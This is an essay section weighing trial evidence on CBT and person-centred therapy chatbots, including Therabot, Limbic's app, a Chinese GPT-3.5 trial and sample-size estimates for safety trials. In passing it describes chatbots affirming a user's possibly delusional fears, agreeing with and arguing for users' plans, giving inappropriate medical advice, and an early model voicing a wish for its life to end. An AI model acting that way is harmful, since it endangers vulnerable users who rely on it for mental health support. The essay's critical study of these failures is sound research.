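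Part of this evidence applies to language models. It suggests that people can use CBT exercises safely without a clinician to choose them, at least if their symptoms aren't severe. A model that presented the programmes' lessons in the same order, and only helped users fill in the worksheets, would probably be about as safe as the programmes.

But a fixed programme is safe partly because it can't tell the woman on the platform every evening that she isn't dangerous, or help the tenant work out which nights his neighbours watch him. A language model writes its own replies to whatever the user brings, and most of the failures described in earlier sections happened in those replies. Calling both "CBT without a therapist" makes them sound more alike than they are.

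A model may also be safer than a simple programme in one respect. If a user types into a worksheet that he plans to kill himself, a simple programme will save the entry and move on to the next lesson. A model may detect the plan, though the tests of crisis responses suggest that it often won't ask a follow-up question.

### Trials of generative AI

The three randomised trials covered here all involved CBT. One tested Therabot, which was built at Dartmouth College. Another tested the company Limbic's app, which combines a language model with separate software for choosing exercises. The third took place in China and was reported in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

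| Trial | People | Compared with | Length | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 US adults with depression, anxiety or risk of an eating disorder | Waiting list | 4 weeks, with a follow-up at 8 | Staff read every message |
| Limbic's app | 540 US adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety | A CBT workbook in PDF form | 6 weeks | Researchers checked weekly reports of adverse events |
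| Chinese trial | 90 adults aged 18 to 30 with symptoms of anxiety | Student counsellors, or no treatment | 4 weeks | Researchers monitored every conversation |

Therabot has the most impressive results. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) lists average reductions of 51% in depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about eating and weight. The effect sizes were all above 0.8, which is conventionally considered large. Users spent an average of about six hours with the chatbot and rated their alliance with it about as highly as people rate theirs with human therapists.

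The 51% is easy to misread because people on the waiting list improved too. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) report that depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points at eight weeks among Therabot's users and by 4.2 points on the waiting list. Therabot might therefore account for 3.7 points, a bit less than half of its users' improvement. That is still a good result for eight weeks.

The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and those who did may have improved partly because they expected to. Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, suggests using a control chatbot that holds a conversation without delivering therapy. In *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI*, a New York Times report in The Star, the Boston psychiatrist John Torous likewise wondered whether ChatGPT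 or a game of Tetris would have done as well. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, replied that a waiting list was a reasonable comparison because most people with mental health conditions get no treatment. He is right if the question is whether Therabot is better than nothing, but a waiting list can't show whether CBT works better than sympathetic listening, which a control chatbot like Kabrel's might well provide.

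Heinz and colleagues report that staff intervened 28 times in the Therabot trial. Fifteen interventions were for participants' safety, for instance when someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 were to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written, such as medical advice. The 106 people in the Therabot group sent about 260 messages each, so staff intervened roughly once per thousand messages. The New York Times reported that a person reviewed each reply before the user saw it, but according to the trial paper, staff intervened after the messages had gone out.

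One in a thousand is a low rate, but it amounts to about one intervention for every four users. If Therabot had been unsupervised, nobody would have corrected the 13 replies or followed up the 15 safety concerns. The trial therefore supports using a CBT chatbot under staff supervision, and gives a rough idea of how often staff need to intervene.

Therabot's developers first trained it on conversations from peer support groups, and it answered a message about depression by saying that it wanted its life to be over. They then trained it on transcripts of therapy videos, after which it replied "Mm hmm, go on" and usually traced the user's problems to a parent within five questions. A model can evidently pick up a listening therapist's mannerisms from transcripts without the understanding that makes them useful. For the final version, more than 100 people spent three years writing examples of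 good replies.

**Limbic's trial** made a fairer comparison because both groups had the same CBT material, one through the app and the other as a PDF workbook. People with the app spent a total of 61 minutes on the material, against 16 for those with the workbook, but their symptoms didn't improve significantly faster. Depression scores fell by 3.0 points with the app and 2.8 with the workbook, and anxiety scores by 2.7 and 3.5 respectively.

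Engagement is a poor measure of treatment if a model can keep people interested for four times as long without improving their average outcome. Limbic points out that people who completed more of the app's "guided sessions", which explore a problem and then recommend an exercise, had larger reductions in anxiety. But only 30% of the group completed one, and they chose to, so they may have been more motivated to begin with.

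Of the three trials, this one is the closest to unsupervised use, since no therapist took part and nobody appears to have read the conversations as they happened. About 37% of people with the app and 38% of people with the workbook reported an adverse event. The similar rates are somewhat reassuring, but the question covered anything from a fall to stress at work, so unrelated events could easily hide a few that the app caused. The trial recorded no serious events related to either treatment, but it had excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves.

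In the Chinese trial, Huang and colleagues gave 30 participants CBT by text from a chatbot that used GPT-3.5, gave another 30 CBT by text from trained psychology and psychiatry students, and left the remaining 30 untreated. They told both treatment groups that their therapist was an AI. Anxiety fell in both, but neither did significantly better than the untreated group in the main analysis. An analysis of those who completed the study favoured the students.

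Participants thought they had benefited much less from the chatbot than from the students. Prejudice against machines can't explain the difference, since everyone believed they were talking to an AI. In interviews, they described the chatbot as accessible and consistent, and the students as more flexible and better at exploring a problem in depth. Psychologists who rated models' CBT sessions found similar weaknesses in flexibility and depth.

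The trial is weak evidence. With 30 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and GPT-3.5 was already old when the trial ran. Huang and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, and the dates they give are inconsistent. They write that they settled the entry criteria in April 2024, after the first round of data collection, but that the trial ran from August to October of that year. They reported no adverse events, but they had excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental illness, and participants could use the chatbot only during scheduled sessions.

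### What the pooled AI trials leave out

The studies so far differ too much for a meta-analysis to make up for the weaknesses of single trials. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants and found a small average benefit (0.30, 95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.59). The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new setting would fall, ran from −0.85 to 1.67. These results are therefore consistent with a new chatbot doing considerable harm or a great deal of good.

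Part of the reason is that many of the chatbots didn't provide therapy. One trial measured anxiety among students on an English-speaking course in China. Another used ChatGPT to help answer patients' questions before knee surgery, with doctors interpreting its replies. These trials are reasonable tests of whether a chatbot can make people less anxious, but they provide very little evidence about CBT or person-centred therapy.

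Zhang and colleagues also found that "social-oriented" chatbots, which mainly offered company or emotional support, did better than "task-oriented" ones, which helped people complete exercises or learn skills. This is the only pooled result that seems to favour listening over technique, but it isn't a reliable comparison of the two therapies. The knee surgery and language-learning chatbots don't represent CBT well, and a companion chatbot isn't a person-centred therapist. The two kinds of chatbot were also tested in different trials, so differences between the trials, such as their participants or control groups, could explain the result.

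Harm is even harder to pool because few researchers measured it. Im and Woo reviewed 14 studies of CBT chatbots, most of them older systems such as Woebot. Their table lists safety as "not reported" for 13 of the studies, all but the one on Therabot. The chatbots generally reduced depression over a few weeks, but almost nobody published how many users got worse. Researchers did count this for self-guided CBT, which is partly why it looks safer than chatbots.

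Allegiance is also likely to be a larger problem in these trials than in trials of human therapists, because a company with a product to sell has more to gain from a good result than a counsellor with a favourite therapy. Limbic tested its own app, and Therabot's developers tested theirs.

### Trials of programs that listen

The oldest comparison between a person-centred program and a more structured one tested a version of ELIZA against MYLO (Manage Your Life Online), a program built by psychologists at the University of Manchester. MYLO looks for key terms in what the user types and responds with questions designed to help people examine a conflict between their own goals, such as how the problem feels right now. The questions come from Method of Levels therapy, not CBT, but they are more purposeful than ELIZA's Rogerian script.

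Gaffney, Mansell and colleagues (2014) compared the programs MYLO and ELIZA in 48 students, and Bird, Mansell and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison with 213. In both trials, distress fell in both groups, and students rated MYLO as more helpful. But in the larger trial, MYLO was no better than ELIZA at reducing distress.

Neither trial had an untreated group, and students who sign up because something is bothering them often feel better two weeks later anyway, so the trials don't show that a Rogerian program from the 1960s works as well as a modern one. They do show that people can prefer one program to another without benefiting more from it, as Limbic also found. They provide little evidence about language models, because neither program could agree with a user's plan or write a persuasive paragraph in favour of it.

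The closest recent study to a trial of a listening model is a pilot by Spring Health, the company behind the VERA-MH safety test. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, by Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, reports on 125 adults with at least mild depression or anxiety who used a chatbot for two weeks in late 2025. The chatbot was instructed to be non-directive and to avoid diagnosis and prescriptive advice. It validated feelings and reflected what people said, but it also helped them set goals and suggested brief coping exercises, so it combined supportive therapy with CBT.

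Depression and anxiety both fell slightly (g = −0.32 for each). The study had no control group, so the improvement could be due to the chatbot, the passage of time or the attention that came with taking part, for which people could earn up to $275. People who started with worse symptoms improved more, but ordinary recovery is also larger in this group, because people tend to join a study when they feel particularly bad.

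The safety results are more informative. The company had excluded people with serious mental illness and anyone who reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks. Ten of the 125 participants (8%) still set off an alert for possible harm within two weeks. Five alerts concerned harm to themselves, two harm to others and three harm from somebody else. The detector was deliberately oversensitive, so some of these were probably false alarms. A clinician read each alert within two hours and decided whether to phone. Screening people at the start doesn't remove the need for someone to respond later.

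Limbic's app offers both styles of therapy, which allows a comparison that its makers didn't plan. Its "Let's Chat" feature follows principles of person-centred therapy and lets users talk about whatever they like. It was the most popular part of the app, and 82% of the group sent it at least one message. People who used it more didn't improve more, whereas people who completed more guided sessions did, at least in anxiety. This is weak evidence that the guided sessions were more effective, because users chose which features to use. For example, people may have gone to "Let's Chat" on their worst days. But it is some of the only evidence that compares the two styles within a single product.

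Another trial, included in Im and Woo's review, compared a CBT chatbot called XiaoE with an e-book and a general-purpose chatbot. Among 148 Chinese students, XiaoE reduced depression more than either. But a general-purpose chatbot isn't a person-centred therapist, and the treatment lasted only a week.

None of these studies compares person-centred therapy with CBT when a language model delivers both. The study of the Talk It Over chatbot had no comparison group, and Kirk's month-long experiment with emotional conversations involved no therapy. A proper test would give the same model two sets of instructions, one for person-centred therapy and one for CBT, and randomly assign people with similar problems to each. This would be cheap for psychotherapy research because researchers wouldn't have to train therapists.

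### How many people a safety trial would need

A trial large enough to compare benefits could still be much too small to compare harms, because harms are rarer. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm in the two groups. The figure 7.84 comes from the usual conventions, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

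If 5.8% of people got worse with one therapy and 9.1% with the other, the rates for self-guided CBT and its control groups, a trial would need about 990 people in each group to detect the difference. Therabot's trial had about 105 in each. To detect a difference between the invented rates used earlier to illustrate serious harm, 20 and 40 in every 10,000 users, a trial would need nearly 12,000 people in each group.

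The same problem applies to reports of no serious harm. If none occurs among n people, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n. That is 0.9%, or 9,000 in every million users, for the 322 people given Limbic's app, and 10% for the 30 people who used the chatbot in the Chinese trial.

Supervision also limits what a trial can show about someone using the model alone, because researchers are ethically obliged to intervene if a participant becomes suicidal. One solution is to count each staff intervention as a failure of the model, even if the participant came to no harm. Therabot's 28 interventions are a count of this kind. Recording the same thing for a person-centred model and a CBT model would let researchers compare how often staff had to intervene with each, without leaving anyone in danger and with far fewer participants than a trial that had to wait for serious harm.
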